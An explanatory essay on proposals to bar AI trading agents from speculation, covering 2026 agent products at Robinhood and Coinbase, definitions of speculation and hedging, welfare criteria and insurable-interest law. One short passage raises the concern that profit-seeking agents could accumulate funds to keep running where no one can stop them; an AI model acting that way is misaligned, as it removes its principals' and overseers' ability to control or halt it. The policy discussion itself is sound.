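# Should AI agents be barred from purely speculative economic activity?

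## What AI agents can do with money, and what a bar would forbid

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with little or no step-by-step approval from a person. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In 2026 several stockbrokers and cryptocurrency exchanges opened their customers' accounts to AI agents, and payment companies built ways for agents to shop. An agent can use its principal's money to meet an obvious need, such as buying a plane ticket. It can also speculate, which means taking on a new price risk to profit from a change in price. A rule against speculation would still let the agent buy the plane ticket, but would forbid it from buying the airline's shares because it expects their price to rise.

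A customer with an ordinary account at Robinhood, an American brokerage app, can connect an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT on her computer, open a second account just for the agent, and move $500 into it. She then types what she wants in plain English. One example in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a certain stock every time it drops 2% or more in a day. The agent watches the price and buys whenever the stock falls that far. If she has let it trade without her approval, she learns of each purchase from a notification on her phone.

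An AI agent connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models operate other software. The connection gives the agent a set of tools, which are commands it can call. In June 2026, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools. Eight only look up information or simulate an order, and the other two place and cancel orders.

### Some financial vocabulary

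A share (also called stock or equity) is part of the ownership of a company. Someone who buys shares hoping they will rise has a long position, and can lose at most what she paid. A short sale is a bet that the price will fall. The trader borrows shares, sells them at today's price, and has to buy them back later to return them. If the price falls from $50 to $30, she makes $20 a share before costs. If it rises to $120, she loses $70 a share, and her possible loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

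A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. In a futures contract, two parties commit to trade a fixed quantity at a fixed price on a fixed date. A bakery that will need flour in March can buy wheat futures now to lock in most of the cost. The contract is a hedge because it reduces the bakery's existing risk from rising wheat prices. A dentist who buys the same contract because he thinks the price of wheat will rise is speculating. An option, another common derivative, gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price.

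Derivatives usually come with leverage, which lets a trader hold a position larger than her deposit. If she deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 worth of futures, a 5% fall costs her $500, half the deposit, and a 10% fall costs her all of it.

Liquidity is the ease with which people can buy or sell something without shifting its price. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that continuously quote one price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and earn the difference. They lose money when the person on the other side of the trade knows something they don't. The Information pointed out that if AI agents react to news faster than people do, market makers may find agents' orders harder to profit from, and may then pay Robinhood less for them than for human orders. Agents with predictable strategies could have the opposite effect.

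A crypto wallet is software that holds the secret keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Whoever has the keys can spend the money, and no bank has to approve them as a customer. Many payments between machines use stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value, such as one dollar for USDC. Staking means locking up tokens to help run a blockchain in return for a reward in more tokens. A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Brokers tend to call these event contracts.

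### What brokers and exchanges offered in 2026

Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading on 27 May, alongside an Agentic Credit Card. The agent could trade only shares, and only with the money in its separate account. The customer got a notification of every trade and a button to disconnect the agent. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that the customer bears the losses. Although the agent can trade in only one account, it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts.

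The rival broker Webull began offering an MCP connection in April, before Robinhood did, according to Finance Magnates' *Webull Lets US Retail Traders Place Trades via Natural Language*. Webull's tool also covers a wider range of products than Robinhood's, with options, futures, crypto and event contracts as well as stocks.

Robinhood has been catching up. In June its agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held. Options came soon after, and Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reported that the rollout of crypto trading was under way by mid-August. By mid-November, according to Finder, agents still could not combine several options in one order, could not transfer, stake or lend crypto, and could not trade futures or event contracts.

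The bigger change was in who could use trading agents. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers can set up inside the app without bringing their own AI. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and saw a demonstration that offered three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In this version, customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood also promised "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. At the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed them as coming soon.

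Finder reports, citing Robinhood, that about 200,000 customers have agentic accounts, with a little over $1.6 billion in trades, or around $8,000 per account. So far people seem to be trying agents out with modest sums. These figures are a better guide to the amount of trading than Roberts's statement that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood's own figure of that size is for how often agents use its tools, which includes checking a price.

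Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, started with riskier products. Agents could trade crypto and derivatives from the day Coinbase for Agents opened, 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). The examples in Coinbase's launch post were less risky. In one, an agent moves a portfolio over several months towards 60% bitcoin and 20% each of two other coins, buying extra when prices dip. *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account* (Daodu, 2026) reports that a September update added US stocks and exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a single share), along with small payments for market data. On 22 October the company declared itself "open for AI agents".

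Coinbase added proper spending limits later, as Bulusu (2026) reported on 12 November in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*. A customer can now cap the size of each order and the total over any 24 hours. Coinbase enforces both caps on its own servers, where neither the agent nor a cleverly worded prompt can change them. Agents also cannot withdraw money, except for data payments of up to 5 USDC each. These protections are real but have two limitations. The caps apply only if the customer sets them, and the isolated portfolio that Coinbase recommends for containing mistakes works only for buying and selling crypto directly. US futures, where leverage makes mistakes most expensive, trade only from the customer's default portfolio, so an agent that trades them cannot be isolated in this way.

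Interactive Brokers (2026) announced a link to Claude on 1 June. Clients can use it to research stocks and draft trade instructions, but they approve every trade themselves.

AI agents can now do ordinary shopping too. Robinhood's card gives the agent its own virtual card number with a spending limit, and the company's examples include buying a pair of sneakers if the price drops below $300 and working through a small firm's order list. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* lists comparable payment services from Stripe, Amazon Web Services, Google, Visa and Mastercard. None of this involves betting on prices, so no version of the bar would forbid it.

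### Three kinds of agent

An agent's mandate is what its principal has authorised it to do, including limits on purpose, amount and time. Mandates vary widely in how much they leave for the principal to decide.

The customer with the 2% rule has an **instructed agent**, one that carries out a trade or strategy its principal has chosen. Her purchases may well be speculative, but the decision to speculate is hers. Robinhood takes this view of all activity in an agentic account, telling customers that "all investment decisions are yours".

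That is harder to accept for an **open-mandate agent**, which is told to make money and chooses how. At launch, Robinhood's example prompts did not yet include "Just make money", as The Decoder drily noted. Products have since moved in that direction. SiliconANGLE describes a range of autonomy at Coinbase, from making a single recommendation, through trading once a day for a week, to running a strategy alone based on a customer's thesis. Robinhood says a Loop will be able to "look for opportunities while you sleep". Customers can also write their own prompts instead of using the examples.

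The line between instructed and open-mandate agents is blurry. One of Robinhood's examples asks the agent to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The customer has picked the theme, but the agent picks every share. Any rule that treats the two kinds of agent differently needs a limit on how much the agent may choose, and a customer can move an agent from one category to the other just by rewording one sentence of the instructions.

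An **ownerless agent** holds its own funds and has no identifiable principal who directs it or answers for it. The brokerage products above are not built for such agents. Robinhood, for example, opens agentic accounts only for existing customers in good standing. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, has argued that agents cannot open bank accounts but can operate through crypto wallets, according to crypto.news. Coinbase's launch post includes "the autonomous agent operating entirely on its own" among those its products cater to. The documentation of Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase started, describes a wallet from which an agent can send USDC, swap tokens and pay for online services. Setting up that wallet still requires an email login, so there is normally a person behind it at the start. The agent becomes ownerless if that person abandons it or if nobody can work out who that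 person was.

### Three versions of the bar

People who say that AI agents should not speculate could mean at least three different rules.

| Version | Whom it binds | A transaction it forbids | A transaction it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bar | Ownerless agents | An agent with its own wallet and no traceable principal buys a token to resell at a higher price | The same agent pays for the computing power it runs on |
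| Middle bar | Ownerless and open-mandate agents | An agent with the instruction "grow this $2,000" picks a chip maker's shares for a quick resale | An agent buys $100 of a stock after each 2% drop, because its principal chose that rule |
| Full bar | All AI agents, even on the principal's instruction | The same $100 purchase after a 2% drop, made for a quick profit | A bakery's agent buys wheat futures to fix the cost of flour the bakery will need |

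The narrow bar would leave Robinhood's and Coinbase's products largely unchanged, since every account there belongs to a customer. The middle bar would restrict the most autonomous uses, such as a Coinbase agent that runs a strategy from a thesis. The full bar would forbid much of what Robinhood advertises to active traders, including its example of an agent that buys "oversold" stocks and sells them when they recover. Some uses are hard to classify. For example, an agent that rebalances a retirement portfolio reduces one risk by selling a holding that has grown too large, but adds another by buying something else with the proceeds. Whether the full bar would forbid this depends on the exact test for speculation.

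Even the full bar would let people speculate themselves and take an AI's advice about it. Clients approve each order at Interactive Brokers, and on Robinhood Agents when trade approvals are switched on, so in those cases the software is not acting as an AI agent in the sense used here. For many customers, the full bar would therefore change only one setting. They could keep the agent's research and draft orders but would have to approve each order themselves. Someone who approves many orders in quick succession may not be exercising judgement, however.

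All three versions would also restrict trades by their purpose, which the current controls do not. Robinhood and Coinbase limit which account an agent may use, which products it may trade, and how much it may commit at a time.

The full bar is best understood as a combination of narrower concerns. Three arguments support it, and some apply to more kinds of speculation than others.

One argument for a bar is that speculation is wasteful, because it mostly moves money from losers to winners and uses up effort and computing power. If that is right, it counts against the customer's 2% rule as much as against anything an agent thinks up by itself, so it supports the full bar. But it counts just as much against human speculators. Singling out AI agents requires a further reason, and the most plausible is scale, since agents let people trade constantly who would never have had the time.

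Another worry is that AI traders may destabilise markets. Roberts imagines agents moving together into or out of some asset, which is easy to picture when millions of customers choose from three models. This risk depends less on who chose the strategies than on how similar they are. Still, a million agents following their customers' own rules will probably act less alike than a million agents all looking for the best trade, so the worry seems to apply most to open-mandate agents.

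The last argument is that profit-seeking agents may escape oversight by building up money and using it to keep running when no one can stop them. This is a serious concern for ownerless agents and a fair one for open-mandate agents with loose limits. It barely applies to an agent that buys $100 of stock on its principal's instructions, from an account she can disconnect with one tap.

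## What counts as speculation

The definition of speculation used so far distinguishes buying a plane ticket from betting on the airline's shares. A rule would also have to handle harder cases, and economists and regulators have defined speculation in different ways.

The economist Nicholas Kaldor, in *Speculation and Economic Stability* (1939, reprinted 1976), defined speculation as buying goods to resell later, or selling them to buy back later, with an expected price change as "the sole motive of action". He excluded gains from using the goods, transforming them or moving them between markets. A baker who buys flour to make bread is therefore not speculating, nor is an importer who ships coffee to a place where it sells for more. Kaldor allowed that merchants sometimes speculate, but he didn't count their ordinary business as speculation.

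Kaldor also proposed measuring a person's speculative stock, which is the amount of something she holds minus the amount she would hold if she expected its price to stay the same. If a café owner normally keeps 50 kg of coffee but holds 200 kg because she expects the price to rise, her speculative stock is 150 kg. If she holds only 10 kg because she expects the price to fall, her speculative stock is minus 40 kg.

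The measure is broader than the definition because it includes the café owner, who will brew her coffee and never resell it. A bar on AI agents should follow the definition here, since a bar based on the measure would also stop a shopping agent from stocking up before a price rise or waiting for a pair of sneakers to drop below $300.

Kaldor's definition leaves out risk. ISDA, a trade body for the derivatives industry, lists another definition, under which speculation means taking on risk to profit from one's view of future prices. This is close to the definition used so far. A farmer who keeps his grain in the barn in the hope of a better price has a speculative stock by Kaldor's definition, but he isn't speculating by the second one because he has taken on no new risk.

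### Investment, hedging, arbitrage, market making and gambling

An investor buys an asset for the income or use it brings, so one test is whether she would still buy it if she expected its price not to change. Someone who buys a flat to rent out usually would. The test works badly for shares in a company that reinvests all its profit instead of paying dividends, because the shareholder's whole return comes from a higher price, even if she holds the shares for thirty years. Applied strictly, the test would classify a good deal of retirement saving as speculation. Regulators can look at the intended holding period instead. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does so in its definition of *positions held with trading intent*, which includes positions "intended to be resold in the short term". But any cut-off between short and long holding periods is arbitrary.

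A hedge must reduce a risk its holder already has, but it is hard to decide how large the hedge should be because that requires a forecast, such as the size of a harvest. An optimistic forecast can make the hedge larger than the actual risk, and the excess is a bet.

Arbitrage means buying and selling the same thing in different markets at the same time. If a token costs $100 on one exchange and $101 on another, a trader can buy on the first while selling on the second and keep the dollar, wherever the price goes next. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, also counts trades in "equivalent" instruments. This makes arbitrage harder to distinguish from speculation. A trader who buys one oil company's shares and sells another's short, for example, is betting that the gap between their prices will close, but it may widen.

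A market maker's profit shouldn't depend on which way the market moves. But it must hold what its customers sell it until it finds a buyer. If it keeps the stock an extra day because it expects a rise, it has started to speculate without placing an order. The FCA puts positions from market making in the same class as positions meant for quick resale, and doesn't try to separate market making from speculation. The Volcker Rule, which restricts American banks' trading for their own profit, had to separate them.

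In gambling, the bet creates the risk. Nobody stands to lose from a spin of the roulette wheel until somebody puts money on it, whereas farmers lose from a falling wheat price whether or not anyone trades wheat futures. Insurance law draws a similar distinction by requiring an insurable interest, which means that the policyholder must stand to lose from the insured event. Derivatives can involve either kind of risk. When a dentist buys wheat futures from a lawyer who has never owned any wheat, the contract gives each of them a risk that neither had before, as a roulette bet does.

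### The American legal test for a hedge

US law has a detailed test for hedges in physical commodities such as corn. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, in the text current in June 2026, a derivatives position is a "bona fide" (genuine) hedge if it meets all of these conditions:

- It substitutes for a transaction or position that comes later in a "physical marketing channel", which is the ordinary trade in the goods themselves.
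- It is "economically appropriate to the reduction of price risks" in running a commercial enterprise.
- It arises from a possible change in the value of assets, liabilities or services. The assets may be ones the person owns, produces, manufactures, processes or merchandises, and expected assets, debts and services count as well as present ones.

A corn farmer who sells futures in spring meets all three conditions. The futures stand in for the sale he will make after the harvest, they reduce his farm's price risk, and that risk comes from a crop he expects to produce. A family fixing the price of its heating oil would probably fail the test, because a household is not a commercial enterprise. None of the conditions refers to what the trader believes about prices, so the test largely avoids the question of motive that Kaldor's definition depends on.

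If the farmer hedges through a swap with a bank (a privately negotiated contract to exchange payments linked to a price), the bank can offset its side with futures, and those futures can count as a hedge too. The bank needs the farmer's written statement that his swap is a genuine hedge, and may rely on it in good faith unless it knows something that would make a reasonable person doubt it.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal speculative position limits* (2021), passing the test only exempts the holder from caps on how many contracts one person may hold. Anyone may speculate below the caps. A bar on speculation by AI agents could use the same test, but mistakes would matter much more, because an agent whose hedge failed the test couldn't hold it at all. A farmer whose hedge fails today can still hold it if it is below the cap.

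The regulation also lists standard hedges and limits their size. A producer's short position may not exceed the output he expects to produce but hasn't yet sold. A manufacturer's long position may not exceed what she expects to need but hasn't yet bought. An agent (in the legal sense, a person or firm acting for another) may hedge goods it doesn't own only if it is responsible for merchandising them and has a contract with their owner.

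### A farmer with too many contracts

Suppose the farmer expects to harvest 50,000 bushels. One corn futures contract covers 5,000 bushels, so ten contracts cover the whole crop. He is convinced that the price will fall, so he sells twenty-five. Ten of these contracts hedge his crop, and the other fifteen are speculation because they cover 75,000 bushels beyond his expected harvest.

The price then rises by $0.50 a bushel. He loses $62,500 on the futures (125,000 × $0.50), while his crop gains $25,000 in value (50,000 × $0.50). Overall he is $37,500 worse off. Other numbers of contracts would have given other results:

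| Contracts sold | Result on futures | Change in value of crop | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | +$25,000 | +$25,000 |
| 10 | −$25,000 | +$25,000 | $0 |
| 20 | −$50,000 | +$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| 25 | −$62,500 | +$25,000 | −$37,500 |

If the price fell by $0.50 instead, every gain would become a loss and every loss a gain. With twenty contracts he stands to gain or lose as much as with none, but he now gains when the price falls.

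Whether a farmer selling corn futures is speculating depends on his whole position, including the corn in the field, so you can't tell from his orders alone. If ten contracts hedge his crop, selling an eleventh is speculative, even though the order looks exactly like the tenth. Whether he is speculating can also change without any trade. If hail destroys half the crop, five of the ten contracts become speculative. A trade that looks like a bet can also remove speculation. If the farmer has sold twenty-five contracts against the full crop, buying fifteen brings him back to the ten that hedge it, although the purchase looks like a bet on rising corn prices.

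A filter that checks an AI agent's orders one at a time therefore cannot identify speculation. A broker that checks the whole account does somewhat better, but still knows nothing about the crop or about accounts elsewhere. To address this, the Code of Federal Regulations requires people to combine the positions in all the accounts whose trading they control. People who claim the hedging exemption must also keep records of their related dealings in the physical commodity. Anyone enforcing a bar on AI agents would need the same kind of information about each principal.

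Even that would leave room for speculation inside a hedge. In *Why Do Hedgers Trade So Much?*, Cheng and Xiong (2014) studied the futures positions of commercial hedgers in American wheat, corn, soybeans and cotton. From 2007 to 2011, these hedgers' short positions averaged between 17% of expected output for corn and 57% for cotton. Hedging only part of a crop makes sense, since a poor harvest tends to raise prices, which partly offsets the loss.

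The annual changes in hedgers' futures positions had a volatility of 50% to 70%, against about 7% for crop yields. Hedgers also sold more futures when prices rose and fewer when they fell. The expected harvest cannot explain this pattern, because a jump in demand, for example, can raise the price without changing the harvest. Cheng and Xiong call such trading "arguably a form of speculation". Their data mix producers with users, who hedge in opposite directions, and they accept that richer theories of hedging might explain some of the movement. But a farmer who moves between three and eight contracts as his opinion of the price changes would always be within the legal limit on size.

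### Defining a pure bet without asking about motive

Economists have tried to identify pure bets by their effects. This is difficult because they normally consider a voluntary trade an improvement, since both sides prefer it. The usual standard is Pareto's, under which a change is good if it makes someone better off in their own judgment and nobody worse off.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, challenge this with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on whether a pillow contained natural down. Joe put the chance at 90% and Bob put it at 10%. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, so they agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each man expected to gain $35 (a 90% chance of winning $50 after paying for the replacement, less a 10% chance of losing $100). The bet was therefore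 an improvement by Pareto's standard, even though it could only move $100 from one man to the other and destroy a good pillow.

Their solution is to judge the bet under one belief at a time, applied to both men, and to try every belief that lies between theirs. In general, let p₁, …, pₙ be the beliefs of the n people involved. A reasonable belief q is any weighted average of these, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. Let uᵢ(x) be person i's utility (roughly, how well off she is) in outcome x, and let E_q be the average under belief q. Giving everyone equal weight, x is **belief-neutral superior** to y if

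E_q[u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)] ≥ E_q[u₁(y) + … + uₙ(y)] for every reasonable q,

with a strict inequality for at least one q. If neither man minds risk, not betting is superior, because the bet costs $50 in total whatever the pillow contains.

A planner who cared more about Joe than about Bob might disagree, so Brunnermeier and colleagues add a version that doesn't depend on such weights. An outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if, for every reasonable q, some alternative makes at least one person better off under q and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from one q to another. Under Joe's belief, for example, he wins an average of $80 from Bob. Bob could give him the $80 without betting, and they would still have the pillow.

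The loss from a financial bet usually comes from added risk rather than visible destruction. If two people with steady wealth bet against each other, both end up with unsteady wealth. If they dislike risk, this makes them worse off under any belief they might share. On this approach, a trade is purely speculative if it lowers the total welfare of the people involved under every reasonable belief. A costless bet between two people who don't mind risk would not qualify, because it only moves money between them.

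The approach assumes that someone can tell when a disagreement comes from mistakes. Brunnermeier and colleagues mostly set aside disagreements that come from different information or different starting assumptions, but in real markets these are hard to tell apart from mistakes. The approach also gives no verdict in some cases. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the pillow is poisonous, and that removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to the public. On Bob's belief, cutting it open does more good than harm, but on Joe's it does the opposite. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner in such cases to leave the market alone.

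Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a smaller change to Pareto's standard. Their starting point is that tastes cannot be wrong but beliefs can. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, swapping fruit is good for both. If Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year because she puts the chance at two thirds and he puts it at one third, at least one of them is mistaken. For a trade that takes people from outcome y to outcome x, Gilboa and colleagues require that:

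- everyone involved prefers x under her own belief, so E_pᵢ[uᵢ(x)] > E_pᵢ[uᵢ(y)] for each person i;
- at least one single belief p exists under which everyone involved would still prefer x, so E_p[uᵢ(x)] > E_p[uᵢ(y)] for each person i.

The oil bet fails the shared-belief requirement because, at even odds, it favors Ann only if the chance of expensive oil is above one half and Bill only if it is below.

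Disagreement alone doesn't make a deal speculative, though. In another of their examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of making $10 million, and Barry gives it 30%. He puts up the $1 million it needs in return for half the profit. Even on his estimate he expects to gain $0.8 million, so his belief justifies the deal for both of them.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove that no pure bet can pass, where a pure bet is one that only moves money among people whose wealth was not at risk beforehand. People who don't enjoy risk will give up certain wealth for a gamble only if they expect to make money on average, and under a single shared belief they can't all expect to make money from each other.

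By this standard, a trade is purely speculative if people want it but no shared belief could justify it for all of them. The standard is practical because nobody has to find out what the traders really believe. However, Gilboa and colleagues only deny that Joe and Bob's bet is an improvement, while Brunnermeier and colleagues conclude that the two would do better not to bet. Justifying a bar requires the stronger conclusion, because the lack of one argument for a trade is not enough reason to forbid it.

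Both standards have trouble with trades that mix risk sharing with disagreement about prices. Suppose the farmer sells his futures to a mill owner who needs to buy 50,000 bushels and has the same wealth and dislike of risk. Without a trade, a $0.50 price change moves each of them by $25,000, in opposite directions. Ten contracts would remove the risk for both. But he expects the price to fall and she expects it to rise, so they trade more than ten.

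If they trade twenty-five contracts, each has $37,500 at stake. That is worse than no trade under any shared belief, so both standards count the deal as purely speculative. If they trade fifteen, each has $12,500 at stake. Five of those contracts are a bet, but the deal as a whole is better than no trade and passes the test of Gilboa and colleagues. Under Brunnermeier and colleagues' approach, ten contracts would be better still, but fifteen are also better than none. A rule against "purely" speculative deals would therefore let an agent attach a bet to any real hedge that was big enough. The American limit on size works better here because it would identify the extra five contracts on both sides.

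The word "purely" would also exempt many share purchases. When a founder with her whole fortune in one company sells some of her shares to a thousand small buyers, she spreads a risk that already existed, and the sale can easily make sense for both sides even if they share the same beliefs about the company. An agent that buys $100 of those shares for a quick resale is speculating by Kaldor's definition but not making a pure bet. If "purely speculative" is read in the economists' sense, the rule would mainly catch event contracts and derivatives between people with nothing to hedge, and would allow much of what the full bar forbids.

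Gilboa and colleagues concede that a modeller could get a bad trade past the shared-belief test by adding a far-fetched possibility in which everybody wins, because a shared belief may then give that possibility some weight. Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only beliefs that lie between those the traders hold, which requires knowing something about the traders' beliefs.

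Gilboa and colleagues imagine regulators applying their test to very large deals. The parties would have to describe the possible outcomes, their existing holdings and the trade, and produce one belief under which nobody loses. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for such limits most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. An open-mandate agent also manages someone else's money, but nobody would file this information for a $100 order. In futures markets, the agent would not know whose risk it was taking on, because a clearing house becomes the counterparty to both sides of each trade.

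## What counts as a principal's real need

Since speculation is hard to define, a rule could instead allow an AI agent only transactions that serve a real need of its principal. Groceries and rent would obviously qualify. Saving, hedging and buying things early are harder to judge, and a regulator could use at least three tests.

### Three tests of need

Under a purpose test, the principal has to name an end that the transaction serves. Her agent may buy a plane ticket because she wants to visit her sister. This fits how people normally talk about needs, and it works well for shopping. The objection is that money can pay for almost anything, so she can attach a respectable end to any bet. If she tells the agent to trade options for her daughter's college fund, she has named an end, perhaps sincerely. A regulator could require that what she buys serve the end directly, as the ticket does,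 but then ordinary saving would fail the test.

Under an exposure test, the transaction has to reduce a risk or meet an obligation that the principal already has. The American test for a genuine hedge applies a version of this to businesses that deal in physical commodities. An agent could pay a tax bill, insure a car, or buy euros for a hotel its principal has already booked. Whether a transaction passes depends on the facts about the principal's finances, not on her motives.

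On its own, though, the exposure test is much too strict. Buying a pair of sneakers doesn't reduce a risk or meet an obligation, so a regulator would have to exempt things people buy to use. Even then, the test would exclude most investment, since anyone who moves savings from a bank account into shares takes on a new risk.

A mandate test requires the principal's instruction to be specific, limited in amount, and valid only until a stated date. "Buy up to 500 litres of heating oil before the end of November" would pass, but "Watch energy prices and do what seems best" would not. This is the easiest test to enforce, because software can compare each payment with a machine-readable mandate. However, passing it is little evidence of need, since "Put $200 on red before midnight" would also pass.

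### Insurance on a stranger's life

Insurance lawyers have used a form of the exposure test for more than 250 years, under the name of insurable interest. In eighteenth-century England, people bought life insurance on politicians and other celebrities, and collected if the famous person died. Posner and Weyl (2012), a law professor and an economist, describe the practice in a draft of *An FDA for Financial Innovation*. Parliament put a stop to it with the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, on the ground that such policies had introduced "a mischievous kind of gaming". Despite its name, the Act also covers insurance on events other than deaths. It has four main provisions:

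- A policy is void if the person it benefits has no interest in the life or event insured.
- The policy must name that person.
- She cannot recover more than the value of her interest.
- Genuine insurance on ships, goods and merchandise is exempt.

A woman who lives on her husband's income can insure his life because his death would cost her that income. A stranger would lose nothing if he died, so a stranger's policy would only be a bet on his death.

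Parliament mentioned only gaming in the preamble, though people sometimes defend the rule as a precaution against murder. Posner and Weyl think gaming is the better reason. An insurer has to pay out after a murder, so it already has a strong incentive to turn suspicious customers away.

Two of these provisions would transfer easily to AI agents. The cap on recovery, like the American limit on the size of a hedge, stops someone with a small risk from placing a large bet. The naming requirement would exclude ownerless agents, since they have nobody to name.

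### Extending the rule to new financial products

Posner and Weyl (2013) proposed reviving insurable interest for modern finance. A firm with a new financial product would need a government agency's approval before selling it, just as drug companies need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency would approve a product if people were likely to use it more often for insurance than for gambling. If that was unclear, the agency could consider other effects, such as whether the product helps money reach good businesses.

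For a product that pays out if some event happens, the draft proposes that officials count the people the event would make poorer and estimate how much the protection is worth to them, compared with the next best way of getting it. Officials would then estimate the demand from speculators. One method is to survey professional forecasters to see how much they disagree, because people bet more on things they disagree about.

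Contracts linked to national economic growth show how such a calculation might go. Two economists estimated that these contracts could be worth about $400 to each American as insurance against a bad economy. But Alp Simsek, one of the economists behind the belief-neutral standard, calculated that people who disagreed as much as professional forecasters do would each lose thousands of dollars in welfare by betting on them. Posner and Weyl still consider the contracts a close call because the prices would give governments and businesses useful information.

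Some financial products can be used for both hedging and betting. A credit default swap, for example, pays out if a borrower such as the Greek government fails to repay its bonds. Someone who owns Greek bonds can use the swap as insurance, while someone who owns none is betting on a default. The agency could approve such a product only for buyers with an insurable interest, and courts would refuse to enforce anyone else's contracts. This conditional approval is the part of the proposal most relevant to AI agents because it depends on who is trading as well as what they trade.

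In *FDA for Financial Innovation*, the economist Cochrane (2012) called the proposal "a terrible idea" but agreed that some financial products need regulation or even a ban. The Reason Foundation, an American think tank, argued that such an agency would have done little to stop risky mortgage products in 2004, because regulators then didn't expect house prices to fall.

Both the Reason Foundation's objection and one of Posner and Weyl's own examples suggest that officials will struggle to predict how people will use a new product. Posner and Weyl think the agency would have approved derivatives based on house prices, since homeowners could use them to insure against a fall, but when an exchange introduced such derivatives in 2006, hardly anyone wanted them. A rule for AI agents could avoid this problem, because checking whether one principal stood to lose from an event doesn't require predicting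 what the whole market will do.

Index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index, create a different problem. Posner and Weyl admit that people who move their savings from a bank into an index fund take on more risk. They still approve of index funds because founders and other large owners bear less risk when many savers share it. That makes sense for an official judging a product, but an exposure test measures only the risk to the agent's own principal, which rises when she switches to an index fund.

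### If people may bet, why not their agents?

The main objection to limiting agents to their principals' needs is that people face no such limit themselves. The argument goes:

1. People may lawfully speculate by hand.
2. An AI agent that follows instructions only extends its principal's hand.
3. Therefore, speculation on the principal's instructions should be lawful too.

The first premise is mostly true, with exceptions such as insurance on a stranger's life. Michael Selig, chairman of the CFTC, said in March 2026 that his agency would not decide which products people may trade and would focus on fraud and manipulation (Chmiel 2026, *CFTC Chief Just Said "We Do Not Decide What You Should Trade"*).

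Posner and Weyl would like more exceptions. They think people gamble because they are foolish, addicted, or looking for entertainment. They count only entertainment as a real benefit, and they think casinos provide it with less risk than financial markets do. If they are right, delegating makes speculation even less worthwhile, because someone whose agent trades while she sleeps misses most of the entertainment. But their argument also applies to human speculation. Anyone who wants to restrict only AI agents has to accept that entertainment is the only real benefit and dispute that casinos provide it with less risk.

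The second premise has a long legal tradition behind it. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* cites the maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means that the acts of an authorised agent count as the acts of the principal. However, the maxim only establishes who is responsible for an act, and the law can still restrict how people do something they are allowed to do. Many places let people fish with a rod but not with dynamite, even though the fisherman is equally responsible for the catch. The case for barring AI agents from speculation therefore depends on whether using an agent changes speculation enough to justify a different rule.

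One possible difference is speed. Posner and Weyl suggest that trading is too fast to be useful when it outpaces the real decisions it could inform, such as a company's decision to issue new shares. By that standard, most shares could trade once a day or even once a week with little loss. A defender of the parity argument can reply that plenty of human trading is also too fast by this standard, and that professional trading firms are far faster than a customer's AI agent. Investors have also long been able to leave limit orders, which are standing instructions to buy if the price falls to a certain level. The broker's computer carries these out faster than anyone could type.

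An agent could also trade on a larger scale than its principal, following forty shares and trading each one every hour while the principal is at work. But a retired person can already trade all day, and few people would think his hundredth order is worse than his third. If the quantity is the problem, a cap on the agent's daily trading would solve it, and Coinbase customers can already set one.

Unlike people trading for themselves, thousands of agents may run on the same model. Selig has raised the possibility that agents built on similar models will make correlated trades, according to EconoTimes in *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, advises brokers to watch for a sudden rise in purchases of, say, small technology companies' shares across many accounts, because a single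 AI tool may be responsible. The defender can point out that subscribers to the same newsletter also buy the same shares, and that we don't forbid one subscriber's order because of all the others. A regulator worried about correlated trades could put limits on the companies that supply the models rather than on their customers.

The worry that no human will notice when something goes wrong is harder to dismiss. Suppose the company in the 2% example turns out to have faked its accounts, and its shares fall by more than 2% on each of the next five days. The agent buys $100 worth every day and spends the customer's entire $500. If she had been trading by hand, she would probably have read the news after the first fall and stopped.

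The defender has two replies. Limit orders would have been just as blind, and would not have notified her after each purchase. An AI agent might even do better than she would, because it can read the news overnight and hold off on buying. But the second reply weakens the parity argument. An agent that decides when to depart from its instructions is using its own judgement, so it is no longer merely carrying out her decisions. The more it notices and acts on, the closer it gets to having an open mandate.

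The parity argument works well for instructed agents with small, fixed limits. The 2% rule is not much worse than a series of limit orders, and problems caused by speed, scale or copies have narrower remedies than a ban. The argument is therefore a serious objection to the full bar. It does not support ownerless agents, which have no principal to act for.

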